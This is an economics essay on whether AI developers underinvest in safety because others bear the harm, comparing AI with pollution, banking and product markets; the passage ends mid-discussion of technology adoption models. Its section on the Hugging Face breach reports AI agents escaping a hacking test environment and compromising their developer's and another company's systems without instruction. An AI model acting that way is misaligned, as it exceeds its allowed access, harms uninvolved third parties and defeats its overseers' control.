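# Is AI risk a negative externality? Why developers might underinvest in safety, and how AI compares with chemicals and banking

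## The dispute and the economics it uses

A negative externality is harm that an activity causes to people who neither chose it nor receive payment for it. Smoke from a factory is the standard example. Economists expect a business to do too little to prevent such harm, because the business would pay for prevention while other people would suffer most of the harm. Many writers on AI policy apply the idea to developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. If such a system helped somebody start an epidemic, most of the victims would have no stake in the company that built it. These writers conclude that developers will spend too little on safety unless someone makes them spend more. Critics accept that AI can harm bystanders but doubt that this explains much about how developers behave.

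A short exchange from June 2024 contains most of the disagreement. Tom Barnes (2024) wrote *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for donors, for Founders Pledge, a non-profit that helps entrepreneurs give to charity. The guide compares AI developers with chemical companies that pollute rivers and with large banks whose failure endangers the whole financial system. Barnes argued that developers will earn enormous profits while society bears the costs, and that fierce competition leaves even well-meaning companies with less and less to spend on preventing harm. Three days after Barnes announced the guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Matthew Barnett replied there that the argument seemed wrong to him. Barnett wrote that AI does have negative externalities, but so does any technology, and AI stands out only in that its effects, good and bad,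 will be large. He added that an existential risk from AI would fall on developers as well as on everyone else, so he found it unclear that developers had any incentive to race dangerously "if they are fully rational and informed of all relevant facts".

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have held. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview about the guide, *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, Barnes called extinction the central case but also included a world in which people stay fairly happy and healthy but lose any real say over the long-term future. The distinction matters to Barnett's point because extinction would kill a developer's staff and shareholders along with everyone else, while it is less obvious that they would lose as much as other people in the second case.

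The dispute involves three diagnoses. The first is that developers spend too little on safety because most of the harm falls on others. The second, Barnett's, is that developers may act unwisely because nobody can easily predict what wide deployment of AI will do over long periods, which he calls the knowledge problem. The third is that developers are competing, so a company may hurry even if it knows the danger and shares in it, because a rival would win if it held back. Barnes holds the first and third views. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said that company heads speak of AI as a possible catastrophe and build it anyway, and that the only rational explanation he could see was a fear that someone else would build it instead.

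The diagnosis affects which response makes sense. Barnett thought that a tax on AI development, or regulation with a similar effect, could make sense if AI's negative externalities were large and its benefits to third parties did not outweigh them. If the problem was ignorance, he preferred that people investigate how AI is likely to develop.

### Costs and benefits that nobody pays for

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the subject its classic treatment in *The Economics of Welfare* in the 1920s. He separated the private net product of an investment, which is what the investor gets, from the social net product, which is what everybody gets. The two differ when someone who sells a service to a customer incidentally helps or harms other people, and nobody can practically collect payment from those who gain or compensation for those who lose. His examples of harm include a landowner whose game-keeping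 fills the neighbour's fields with rabbits, and motor cars that wear out the public roads.

Ronald Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, put numbers on another of Pigou's cases, a railway whose engines throw sparks onto the land beside the track. A second daily train provides services worth $100 a year and costs $50 a year to run, so the railway runs it. But its sparks burn $60 worth of crops a year. The second train therefore causes a net loss of $10 a year, and a railway that had to pay for the fires would cancel it. Economists say that a company internalises a cost when it bears that cost, whether by choice or because a court or a tax forces it to.

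The externalities that matter for the dispute are mostly what Thomas Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, calls technical ones: indirect effects on what other people can consume or produce. A poisoned river has such effects, and so would a cyberattack that shut a hospital. Other losses from a new technology are offset by someone else's gain. If AI translation halves the price of translating a contract, translators lose income, but their customers save that money. Pigou made this argument about the owners of outdated machinery, and concluded that it would be a mistake to count their losses as a social cost of the new machines, since the buyers' gain offsets them. One can still want to help the translators, but their losses don't show that the developer should have built less.

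Externalities can also be positive, meaning benefits to people who do not pay for them. Pigou thought scientific research was the most important example, because discoveries often have unexpected uses and many improvements can be neither patented nor kept secret. Such research is close to being a public good, which *Public Goods*, a textbook chapter from Open Oregon, defines as both nonrivalrous (one person's use leaves as much for the next) and nonexcludable (keeping people from using it is costly or impossible). Published safety research meets both conditions. If a developer publishes a method for detecting deception in its models, every rival can use it for free. Each developer therefore has some reason to wait for another to do the research, and the theory predicts too little of it even from developers whose products harm nobody.

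### A model of safety spending

A small piece of mathematics makes the claim about underinvestment exact. Let a developer spend an amount s on safety. Let p(s) be the probability of a disaster, which falls as s rises, and let H be the harm the disaster would do, in dollars. Finally, let b be the share of the harm borne by the developer, somewhere between 0 and 1. A developer that cares only about its own costs chooses s to make this sum as small as possible:

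s + b·p(s)·H

The developer keeps spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of the expected harm that it bears. Society bears all of the harm, so its b is 1, and its best level of spending, which economists call the social optimum, is where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm to anyone. If b is below 1 for the developer, it spends less than that.

An invented case shows by how much. Suppose that without any safety spending the chance of disaster is 10%, that each further $100 million cuts the remaining chance by a factor of about 2.7, and that the disaster would cost $100 billion. In symbols, p(s) = 0.10·exp(−s/100) with s in millions of dollars, and H = 100,000 in the same unit. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives

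s = 100·ln(100·b)

The best amount for society to spend, with b = 1, is about $461 million, which leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster. A developer that bears 5% of the harm spends about $161 million and leaves a 2% chance, which is twenty times as high. In this example, the remaining risk is 0.1% divided by b as long as b is above 1%. When b is 1% or lower, the developer spends nothing and the full 10% risk remains.

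Society's optimum still leaves some risk, because getting from 0.1% down to 0.01% would cost another $230 million and prevent only $90 million of expected harm. Developers therefore underinvest only if they spend less than the optimum, and a lopsided budget alone can't show that. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Barnes estimated that the world spent about $250 on making AI more capable for each $1 on making it safe, comparing some $25 billion of investment in generative AI in 2023 with roughly $100 million from philanthropists. He guessed that the ratio for spending inside the developers was something like 100 to 1. These ratios may well reflect underinvestment, but confirming it would require knowing how much harm the next safety dollar would prevent.

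The model is deliberately simple. It has a single developer, which knows the function p(s) exactly, has no competitors, and can express every harm in dollars. The developer is also assumed to build the system, and chooses only how carefully to do so. This last assumption matters for Barnett's remark about benefits. Large public benefits are a reason to want more AI built, but they do not close the gap between $161 million and $461 million unless safety work also delays those benefits.

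### Taxes, bounties and bargains

Pigou held that the state could remove such a gap with taxes on activities that harm third parties and subsidies for activities that help them. In the invented case, the tax would charge the developer for the 95% of expected harm that falls on other people. The charge would be $1.9 billion if the developer spent $161 million on safety and $95 million if it spent $461 million, so it would now choose to spend $461 million. The charge has to fall as the risk falls, because a flat fee for developing AI would not change how much the developer spends on safety.

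A bounty can produce the same level of safety spending. If the government paid 95 cents of every dollar spent on safety, the developer would bear 5% of the cost of safety and 5% of the harm, so it would weigh the two in the same proportion as society does. Coase, crediting the economist Francesco Forte, noted that Pigou himself listed smoke prevention among the services that go unpaid. This suggests a bounty for the factory, whereas most economists of Coase's day would have taxed the smoke.

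From this, Coase argued more generally that harm is reciprocal. Protecting the victim harms whoever does the damage, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. His best-known illustration is an English court case. A London confectioner had used heavy mortars and pestles in his kitchen for decades when the doctor next door built a consulting room against the kitchen wall and found that he could not hear his patients' chests over the noise. The doctor won an injunction, but Coase pointed out that the two men could still strike a bargain. If running the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could pay the doctor to put up with the noise. If the confectioner had won and quiet had been worth more, the doctor could have paid him to stop. If bargaining cost nothing, the ruling would affect who paid whom, but whether the machinery ran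 would depend only on whether it was worth more than the quiet.

The hypothetical developer could make a bargain of this sort with the public. Raising its safety spending from $161 million to $461 million would cost it about $205 million, after subtracting the reduction in its own expected losses. Everyone else's expected losses would fall by about $1.8 billion, so any payment to the developer between those two amounts would leave both sides better off.

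Such a bargain depends on conditions that Coase called very unrealistic. The parties must find one another, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side complies, and any of these steps can cost more than the bargain is worth. A doctor and a confectioner might manage it. But an AI disaster could hurt billions of people, some of them not yet born, and each has a reason to let the others pay. Coase thought government regulation was especially likely to improve matters when a harm, such as smoke, affected very many people. He also warned that regulators are fallible and expensive and that doing nothing is sometimes the cheapest course, so on his account, identifying an externality does not settle what to do about it.

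### Three questions that the debate runs together

Barnes and Barnett both say that AI imposes costs on people outside the transaction. In the model, this means only that b is below 1, which is true of nearly every business that can harm third parties.

The comparisons with chemicals and banking address a separate question, which is whether the externality is larger for AI than for other technologies. It could be larger because b is smaller, so developers escape more of the harm, or because H is larger, so there is more harm in total. Helbling observes that such indirect effects are sometimes tiny and become a problem when they are large, so their size matters more than whether they are unusual. Cars and factories have ordinary externalities, and governments regulate both. Even if Barnett is right that AI is not special in this respect, developers might still underinvest in safety for the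 same reason that a factory owner does.

The hardest question is whether the externality causes the underinvestment, because different causes can produce the same behaviour. The developer that bears 5% of the harm spends $161 million on safety, which leaves a 2% risk of disaster. By the same formula, a developer that bears all of the harm would spend the same amount and leave the same risk if it believed the initial chance of disaster was 0.5% when it was really 10%. So would a developer that bears all of the harm and knows the true odds, but loses $19 of business to faster rivals for every dollar it spends on safety.

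These companies' budgets look the same from outside, but the companies would respond to different remedies. Charging for harm to others would lead the developer that bears 5% of the harm to spend more on safety. It would not change spending by the developer with the wrong estimate, which already counts all the harm it expects and needs better information about the risk. The developer losing business to rivals already has that information. It would spend the full $461 million if its rivals also had to slow down for safety, because it would no longer lose customers by being cautious.

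## The case that developers underinvest because others bear the harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) includes market failures among the reasons why AI risk is hard to manage. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which makes no policy recommendations. It argues that private companies have less incentive to prevent harm when it is diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace to its source, and that many of the potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Developers may therefore invest too little in research and other work that would reduce those harms.

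Each of these features lowers b, the share of the harm that the developer bears in the model of safety spending. Suppose an AI model helps criminals cheat ten million people out of $20 each. The victims lose $200 million between them, but none of them would hire a lawyer to recover $20. They could pool their claims in one lawsuit, but they would have to show which model the criminals used and what its developer did wrong. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer shares responsibility with users and with the companies that build and run applications on its model, and that outsiders can't see everything it does to manage risk. If victims win one case in five, the developer expects to pay a fifth of the harm. Delay reduces this further, because a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats a $1 million payment due in twenty years as a cost of about $150,000 today.

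Customers can protect themselves better than third parties can. A hospital that buys an AI system can ask for test results, negotiate over who pays if the system fails, and switch to a competitor. Someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic image, an example from Bengio and colleagues, has no contract with the developer and no purchase to withdraw. A developer that blocks such images pays for the filter and may lose the customers who want to make them, while most of the benefit goes to people who have never paid it anything. The victims may also live in a different country from the developer, which makes it harder for their government to help them.

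Developers lose something when their products hurt strangers. Customers and employees may leave, and legislators may respond with rules developers dislike. The argument that developers underinvest in safety requires only that these losses add up to less than the whole harm.

### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

Even if every victim could identify the developer, sue it and win, the developer couldn't pay more than it has. Lawyers call a person or company judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages it owes. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains how this affects the care people take. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with a $100,000 liability like one with a $30,000 liability, because he loses everything either way. Shavell also imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets that plans to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of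 dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on making it safe.

In Shavell's model, an injurer with assets y could cause a loss L that is larger than y. Taking care costs him x and lowers the probability p(x) of an accident. Under strict liability, an injurer pays for any harm he causes, however careful he was. If he is also neutral towards risk, he minimises

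x + p(x)·y

because y is all that a court can take from him. This is the earlier model of safety spending with b equal to y/L. He takes no care at all if his assets are small enough, and above that point he takes more care the more he has to lose. In the invented case of a $100 billion disaster, a developer with assets of $5 billion has a b of 5%, so it spends $161 million on safety instead of the best amount, $461 million.

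The problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes an injurer pay only if it took less than due care. Taking due care then removes the threat of liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes an accident less likely. Suppose a court sets due care at $461 million of safety spending. The developer with $5 billion would still spend only $161 million, because that spending plus a 2% chance of losing $5 billion has an expected cost of $261 million. But a developer with more than about $37 billion would spend the full $461 million, even if its assets fell far short of the $100 billion harm.

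That result depends on a court knowing what due care would have been, which is a serious difficulty in AI cases. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, and that this makes it harder to write testing standards or assign liability.

Insurance doesn't solve the problem either. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of his premium would cover losses he would never have had to pay. Shavell concluded that risk-neutral injurers would buy no coverage. Those who dislike risk might buy some, but being insured could make them less careful if the insurer couldn't observe their precautions.

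A developer could pay for only a tiny fraction of the harm from the worst disasters. The Stanford economist Charles Jones reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a harm of $80 quadrillion, which is 80,000 times the value of a developer worth $1 trillion. The developer could pay even less than this ratio implies, because its value consists largely of profits that investors expect it to make later, and a catastrophe would wipe out most of them. The $10 million figure is crude, since policymakers derive it from what people in a rich country will pay to avoid small risks. But a figure one hundredth as high would still put the harm at 800 times the company's value.

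Such a developer would still have $1 trillion of its own to lose, so by the formula in the invented case it would spend about $691 million on safety, which leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. But the disaster would cost the world $80 quadrillion, so the remaining expected loss is $8 trillion. Another $100 million of safety spending would remove about $5 trillion of that, and the developer would have no financial reason to spend it. These amounts assume that each $100 million keeps cutting the risk by the same factor, which real research is unlikely to do for long. Even without that assumption, a developer that can lose only $1 trillion has the same financial incentive to prevent a disaster whether it would cost the world $2 trillion or $80 quadrillion.

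After human extinction, there would be no court to award damages, so lawsuits could deter developers from risking extinction only by punishing them for smaller accidents that happen first. The people who run a developer would also die. Barnett's objection is based on this, whereas Shavell's argument concerns only money.

### Research that rivals can use for free

The third mechanism, that published safety research is a public good, would operate even if courts worked perfectly. Suppose a new method for detecting deception in models would cost $50 million to invent and would save each of ten developers $20 million in expected losses. Together they would save $200 million, but a developer that paid for the work alone would lose $30 million.

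Keeping a safety method secret can restore some of the incentive to invest in safety, because the developer may be able to advertise a safer product. But nine other developers then go without the method, and the public remains exposed to their mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that commercial considerations already make it difficult for developers to share information about their risk assessments.

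This mechanism affects some kinds of safety work more than others. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions and makes fewer errors, so developers have commercial reasons to work on reliability. Underinvestment should be worst in research that makes disasters less likely without improving the product, and in research that mainly helps other developers.

### The breach of Hugging Face

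An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence for these arguments. OpenAI was running internal tests of how well several of its models could hack. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models got out of the test environment and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack Hugging Face, which had no part in the tests.

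The direct damage appears to have been small. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the only customer content involved was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests, and it reported no effect on customers' other models and data. The breach evidently didn't ruin Hugging Face, which Nvidia later agreed to buy for $12.93 billion.

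Hugging Face still had to contain the attack and reconstruct some 17,000 actions to find out what had happened. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that commercial AI tools blocked its requests for help because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. Z.ai thus helped to limit damage caused by another developer's models, which is an example of a positive externality.

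OpenAI bore costs as well. It had to repair its own systems, and it said in an update to its first statement on the breach that it had brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check what the models had done to its own network, to Hugging Face and to other third parties (OpenAI, 2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also assessed the models' behaviour. No public accounting compares OpenAI's losses with Hugging Face's, so we can't calculate what share of the harm OpenAI bore.

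Hugging Face asked OpenAI for public goods rather than damages. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release complete records of what the models had done and to provide the wider research community with $100 million worth of computing power, so that researchers and developers could build better defences. The records would have been useful to every company that might face a similar attack.

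Delangue also said he would not sue because Hugging Face, with about 200 people, had neither the resources nor the desire for long litigation against the largest AI developers, and because he thought cooperation mattered more. *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, summarises the CNN interview in which he said this. Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) adds that OpenAI tried to invest $100 million in Hugging Face after the attack, but the talks failed. The investment would not have been compensation, because OpenAI would have received a stake in return. Neither Infobae nor the later news reports on the lawsuits mention any payment of damages.

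Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco and asked for a court order to keep the company's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) out of other people's systems. It claimed that the incident had forced it to divert staff and money to explaining what happened to regulators and civil society. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he wanted the law to tie such harm to a responsible person or company, which is close to what economists mean by internalising a cost. According to Infobae, specialists described the suit as the first public attempt to hold a developer responsible for an incident that AI systems caused on their own.

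California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had made only 27 of these incidents public. The allegations remain unproven. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by the two OpenAI entities the state is suing, the penalties would total $400,000. The court could count far more violations, and the profits OpenAI would have to give up might be much larger than the penalties.

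The difference between 27 and 80 affects whether reputation can substitute for liability, because customers can't punish a developer for an incident they never hear about. There may be good explanations for OpenAI's accounting of its own incidents, and many of the 80 may have harmed nobody, but people outside the company couldn't judge either point for themselves.

It is less clear whether the breach happened because OpenAI expected others to bear the harm. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta blaming a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their tests and failed to act on them. A developer might neglect such signs because it expected others to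 bear the harm, but also because it did not understand them or was in a hurry. OpenAI's own infrastructure was also at risk, so it had selfish reasons to be more careful than it was. OpenAI replied to the lawsuit that every major AI company had identified the same challenge. If that is right, it suggests a cause common to all developers, but that cause could be either bad incentives or shared ignorance.

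### How much a society should spend

Jones approached underinvestment by estimating how much it would be worth paying to make an AI catastrophe less likely. He started with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP, through lost economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think advanced AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade.

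If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, this is $5,000 per person per year. Jones concludes that investing 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is.

That condition matters a great deal because the $5,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. If the money removed only a fifth of it, the benefit would be worth $1,000 per person per year, or a little over 1% of GDP. The result depends just as much on the size of the risk. Someone who thought the chance of catastrophe was 1 in 10,000 would value its removal at $50 per person per year, which is still around $17 billion a year for the whole United States.

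Jones's formal model weighs what people give up now against their chance of surviving to enjoy the future, under a range of assumptions about the danger and how well spending reduces it. In most of the cases he considered, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified even if the welfare of future generations counted for nothing. Klement's *preventing the terminator scenario* reports that the best amount is 8.3% of GDP a year if the risk over ten years is half as large as in the main case, 5.9% if spending can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if the calculation includes the value of future generations.

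These percentages look more exact than they are. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was. Nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety work removes, and the estimates of the risk are informed guesses. But quite different guesses mostly lead to 1% of GDP or more, and that finding deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

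*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous forum post summarising the paper, gives the range as 1% to 8% of American GDP, or about $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. The lower figures match, but $1.5 trillion is closer to 5% of GDP, and 8% would be about $2.3 trillion. An OOM is an order of magnitude, so the title means that the world spends less than a thousandth of what it should on AI safety.

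Actual spending is much harder to establish. Barnes's estimates for 2023 imply a total of about $350 million, with $100 million from philanthropists and about $250 million from developers if his guess of 100 to 1 held for all investment in generative AI. This figure is rough, leaves out governments, and comes from a year when the industry was far smaller. But even if safety spending worldwide had since grown a hundredfold, to $35 billion, it would be about an eighth of $290 billion, the low end of what Jones's results would justify for one country.

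So there is probably a large gap, unless the risk is much smaller than Jones assumed or extra money would achieve very little. Developers may not be responsible for all of it. Jones's calculation counts the life of every American, while a developer weighing only its own losses would choose to spend less. Some of the spending he thinks worthwhile might be a job for governments anyway, as pandemic preparation is.

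The record of governments also makes the cause of underinvestment harder to identify. A national government answers to the people who would die, so it should care about far more of the harm than a company does. Yet *Longtermism's Limited Role* (Shulman and Thornley) argues that governments too should spend much more on preventing catastrophes such as nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, and that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to show this. Part of the explanation may be an externality between countries, since each can wait for another to pay for research that protects everybody. But voters and officials may also not believe in the danger, or not know what to do about it. Americans accepted a loss of 4% of GDP once people around them were dying of Covid. If nobody can yet see the harm from AI as clearly, developers and governments could both spend too little even if they cared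 about every victim.

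## The case that AI is not unusual and that ignorance is the real problem

Replying to Barnes, Barnett argues that AI isn't special merely because it harms outsiders, and that its benefits to people who don't pay for them may outweigh that harm. The worst catastrophes would hit developers too, Barnett adds, so if developers are careless anyway, the likely reason is ignorance, and the first response should be to find out more.

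The first step is hard to dispute, but it does little to settle whether AI should be regulated, since ordinary externalities can also justify regulation. The second step matters more because it could reverse the sign of the calculation.

### Benefits that developers do not collect

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create. William Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that American businesses outside farming kept about 2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. At that rate, a developer that made $10 billion in profit from an AI system would have created about $500 billion in value. Consumers pay for what they buy, so their gain isn't strictly an externality. But a developer that cares only about profit will ignore that gain when deciding what to build, just as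 it ignores harm to strangers.

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the return to society from all American research and development. (This is Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones who studied safety spending.) They imagined that the country stopped all research for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects. It would save a year's research spending, about 2.7% of GDP. But it would reach every later level of income a year late, which would leave it 1.8% poorer in each future year. If future income is discounted at 5% a year, the ratio of benefits to costs is

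(0.018 / 0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

so a dollar of research produces $13.30 of benefits on average. The figure falls to $8.10 if the benefits take ten years to arrive, and to $4 if the calculation includes all the new equipment that workers need in order to use the new ideas. It rises above $20 under some assumptions about health and about growth that official statistics miss. Jones and Summers found it difficult to get below $4. An extra dollar of research might return less than the average dollar, but in their calculations it still returned between $3.70 and $11.40.

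This is good evidence that innovation in general benefits people who did not pay for it. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the estimate averages over innovations as different as vaccines and jet engines. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that used the same method for its own estimate, said it was very uncertain how much weight to give the result.

The calculation also leaves out the harms that matter most here. The negative effects Jones and Summers discuss are companies taking business from one another, teams duplicating each other's research, and early discoveries leaving only harder ones for later. Pollution and disasters aren't among them, and would affect the estimate only if they slowed economic growth, which a catastrophe that has never happened can't have done. So the research supports Barnett's claim that the benefits are large, but it can't show whether they exceed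 the expected harm from AI.

### Why large benefits do not remove the case for safety

Other people could gain or lose overall, depending on how much they benefit from the system. The developer in the invented case, which would bear 5% of a $100 billion disaster, spends $161 million on safety and leaves a 2% chance of disaster. The expected harm to other people is therefore $1.9 billion. Suppose the developer sells its system for one year, until a better one replaces it. On average, other people gain $3.1 billion overall if they receive $5 billion of benefits that year, but lose $900 million if they receive only $1 billion.

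In the first case, a flat tax on building the system could be a mistake, because it might prevent something that makes other people better off on average. But the developer should spend more on safety in both cases. Raising its safety spending to $461 million would cost an extra $300 million and reduce expected damage by $1.9 billion, a net gain to the world of $1.6 billion whatever the system's benefits. A government could sensibly subsidise the system and charge for its risks at the same time.

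The exception is safety work that delays the benefits. If the extra precautions kept the $5 billion system off the market for six months, other people would lose $2.5 billion of benefits, which is more than the $1.6 billion the precautions are worth. The precautions would be worth taking only if they caused a delay of less than about four months.

In 2025 Barnett accepted that competition could lead developers to take more risk, but he doubted that the best pace for society was much slower than the actual one. He also pointed out that slowing AI down can have externalities too, because the politicians who do it may get the credit while the harm falls on the whole world.

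Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, gives rough numbers for when he would accept delaying AI. He would accept a one-year delay that reduced the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one point, because faster medical progress might have saved nearly a billion people who would die in the meantime.

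That last figure looks too high. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, so a ten-year delay would cause somewhat over 600 million deaths even if AI could have prevented every death from the first day. His conclusion still holds, since one percentage point of extinction risk means 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today. But on the corrected figures, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about three quarters of a percentage point. If AI could prevent only a tenth of deaths, a reduction of less than a tenth of a point would be enough.

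Barnett deliberately leaves future people out of these sums, because he thinks nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and because AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who does count future people should accept longer delays. Future people are also the clearest example of third parties, since they can't buy anything from a developer, sue it or vote for politicians who would regulate it.

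Barnett's support for faster development depends mostly on the factual beliefs that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely reduce the risk. Someone who put the risk at 10%, and thought a year of safety work could remove a tenth of it, could use the same method and favour a year's delay.

### How markets reward safety

Developers also have commercial reasons to be careful. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how these work in most industries. If customers know how safe a product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it. A company that releases one anyway may lose its reputation, face lawsuits or provoke burdensome regulation. If it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, it has good reason to weigh these consequences. In a perfect market where everyone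 was fully informed, companies would spend the right amount on product safety without intervention.

Askell and her colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, thought these incentives were weaker for AI. Customers can't tell how often a neural network will fail by inspecting it. Developers may be overconfident about their own systems. Some of the harm also falls on third parties, such as defendants when a court uses biased software to predict who will reoffend.

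Barnett has overconfident developers in mind. But customers can be the ignorant ones, and a developer that knows its product is dangerous can profit from their ignorance. If buyers can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one, they will pay the same for both, and the developer that spent money on safety won't get it back.

A recent model suggests that competition between an AI developer's customers can increase spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considered one developer that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the agency and the developer can reduce such errors by training the model on more safety data. The agency's cost per unit of output is

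a + d/(k + n^ρ)^β

where a is what the cost would be with a perfectly trained model and d is the size of the penalty for imperfect training. The agency's own safety data is k and the developer's is n. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, because the developer's data is less relevant to the agency's work, and β measures how quickly errors decline as data increases. The developer chooses n first and then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency then chooses k, and finally the agencies compete for customers.

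An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. The agencies therefore spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. If there are enough of them and their services are similar enough, they also spend more than would maximise the combined gains of businesses and consumers. Tsoy's main measure of those gains doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to consumers, so this result doesn't mean that the agencies' chatbots are too safe.

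The developer, on the other hand, may spend too little. Suppose some extra training would cost it $12 million and save each of three agencies $5 million. If the developer could raise each agency's fee by only half of what that agency saved, it would collect $7.5 million and would not do the training. The agencies would save $15 million in total, so they would gladly pay for the training together, but they negotiate separately. The developer therefore underinvests even though nobody outside the market is harmed.

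Tsoy also found that stronger competition can reduce total safety spending because it lowers the profits that fund that spending. The model has only one developer, so it can't show whether competing developers would race. It also assumes that the agencies are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the others. The model supports the view that markets can restrain everyday errors, at least among businesses that use AI, but it excludes catastrophic risks and so gives no reason to expect the same restraint on disasters.

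### Learning about AI by using it

Third, Barnett argues that these private incentives extend to the worst disasters, because a developer's staff would fear their own deaths even without the threat of a lawsuit. In 2025 he argued more broadly that the people who build AI stand to receive a large share of both its benefits and its risks. Askell and colleagues partly agree. They think a company won't treat widespread harm as an externality if the harm also affects the company or its customers, but that it may still give the harm too little weight.

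If developers do have enough to lose, the knowledge problem is the most natural explanation for dangerous behaviour. A developer might test a model thoroughly and still fail to foresee what happens when millions of people come to depend on it, or when criminals find uses for it that nobody tested.

In 2024 Barnett's answer to ignorance about AI risk was investigation, but by 2026 he put much more weight on experience. He argues that planes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and improved the next version. On this view, a pause in AI development would mostly interrupt this learning. He adds that language models have become better at following instructions and keeping to their safety guidelines, and he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is a pretence.

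The breach of Hugging Face, six months after he published this, partly fits his account because it exposed weaknesses that developers could then try to fix. But learning from accidents creates a negative externality whenever the accidents harm people other than those running the experiment.

Learning from accidents also works only if the accidents are small enough to recover from. A plane crash kills the people on board, and investigators then help make later planes safer. Askell and her colleagues warned that waiting for AI systems to fail would be especially dangerous if some failures were catastrophic or irreversible, and they expected such failures to become more likely as systems grew more capable.

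### How ignorance makes the externality worse

The best reply to Barnett is that ignorance and externalities are compatible explanations. A developer that doesn't know whether its system is dangerous has to decide how long to wait and how much to spend on finding out, and both decisions depend on how much of the harm the developer would bear.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled how quickly an economy should adopt a technology while people are still learning about its dangers. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but people become more optimistic as time passes without one. Let μ be the probability they give to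 a disaster ever happening, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it was going to. Then

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Suppose people start with μ at 20%, and λ is 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after twenty, to about 3%.

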